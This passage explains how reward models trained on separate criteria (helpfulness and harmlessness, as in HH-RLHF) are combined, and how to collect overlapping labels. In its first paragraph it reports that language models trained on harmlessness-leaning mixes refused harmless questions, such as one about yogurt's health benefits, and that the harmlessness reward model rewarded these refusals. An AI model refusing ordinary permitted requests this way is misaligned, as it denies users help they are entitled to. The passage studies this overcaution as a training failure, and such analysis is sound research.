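Training a separate model for each criterion doesn't create the missing labels. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained language models to follow a stated mix such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", with rewards from two small models, each trained on one half of HH-RLHF. When the mix leaned towards harmlessness, the language models refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness model rewarded these refusals, while another harmlessness model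 not used in the training penalised them. The problem affected every training method compared, but it did not appear on BeaverTails, whose prompts are harmful and should be refused. The two reward models ranked pairs of responses to HH-RLHF's prompts in the same order only 26% of the time, so the harmlessness model was close to the reverse of the helpfulness model.

How much overlap a developer needs between the prompts used to train each criterion depends on how the scores are combined. Meta's rule for Llama 2 mostly uses each score on the kind of prompt its model was trained on, so it needs little overlap. Safe RLHF's reward minus cost and OpenAI's product of two scores need both numbers for every response, so a safety model that gives low scores to answers about yogurt would distort the reward on ordinary requests. ArmoRM's safety head was trained only on BeaverTails, so its score for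 a recipe is an extrapolation, and the gate's weight on that head determines how much an error there affects the final reward.

Relabelling can supply the missing combinations if the judge applies one standard to every kind of prompt. The new labels will then reflect how the judge interprets the criterion, as GPT-3.5's labels did.

### Which prompts to label under several criteria

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that changes to the model can help only to a limited extent and that developers should collect data differently. They suggest asking labellers for their reasons and showing them two responses that differ in a single feature. The cheapest step for a pooled dataset is to send some of each source's prompts to labellers who work under another source's instructions. For HH-RLHF, relabelling a random tenth of both collections this way would take about 16,000 new judgments. PKU-SafeRLHF's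 double labels can't replace these judgments, because nearly all its prompts concern harm.

Overlap is possible even if the harmlessness and helpfulness labellers judge different recipe questions. But a developer learns more when both groups label the same pairs, because those labels show directly how often the criteria conflict. A useful sample would contain some pairs with both labels and some with only one.

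*Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues, 2024) studies a model that infers from a user's past choices which of two criteria the user follows. One choice identifies the criterion if the two disagree on that pair and gives no information if they agree. If a share c of pairs conflict, the best possible guess after one choice is therefore wrong (1 − c)/2 of the time, or 25% when half the pairs conflict. In an experiment with UltraFeedback's helpfulness and honesty ratings, models trained on data with 50% conflicting pairs were clearly worse at identifying the user's criterion than models trained with 75% or 100%.

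A developer shouldn't collect only conflicting pairs, though. If every training pair conflicts, honesty is always the opposite of helpfulness, and a model can fit the labels by learning one criterion and reversing it. It would then score an answer that is both honest and helpful too low on one criterion. Conflicts are also hard to find before anyone has labelled the pairs. A developer could look at pairs on which an existing helpfulness model and an existing harmlessness model disagree, but the yogurt example suggests that on ordinary prompts many of those disagreements will be the harmlessness model's mistakes. Human labels are most useful on these pairs because they can correct the mistakes as well as record the real conflicts.

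The amount of labeling needed rises quickly with the number of criteria. Five criteria and eight kinds of prompt make 40 combinations, and a pool of eight datasets with one criterion each covers only eight of them. The HH-RLHF experiment had two criteria and two kinds of prompt, so it doesn't show whether a tenth of the labels would be enough to cover the other 32.
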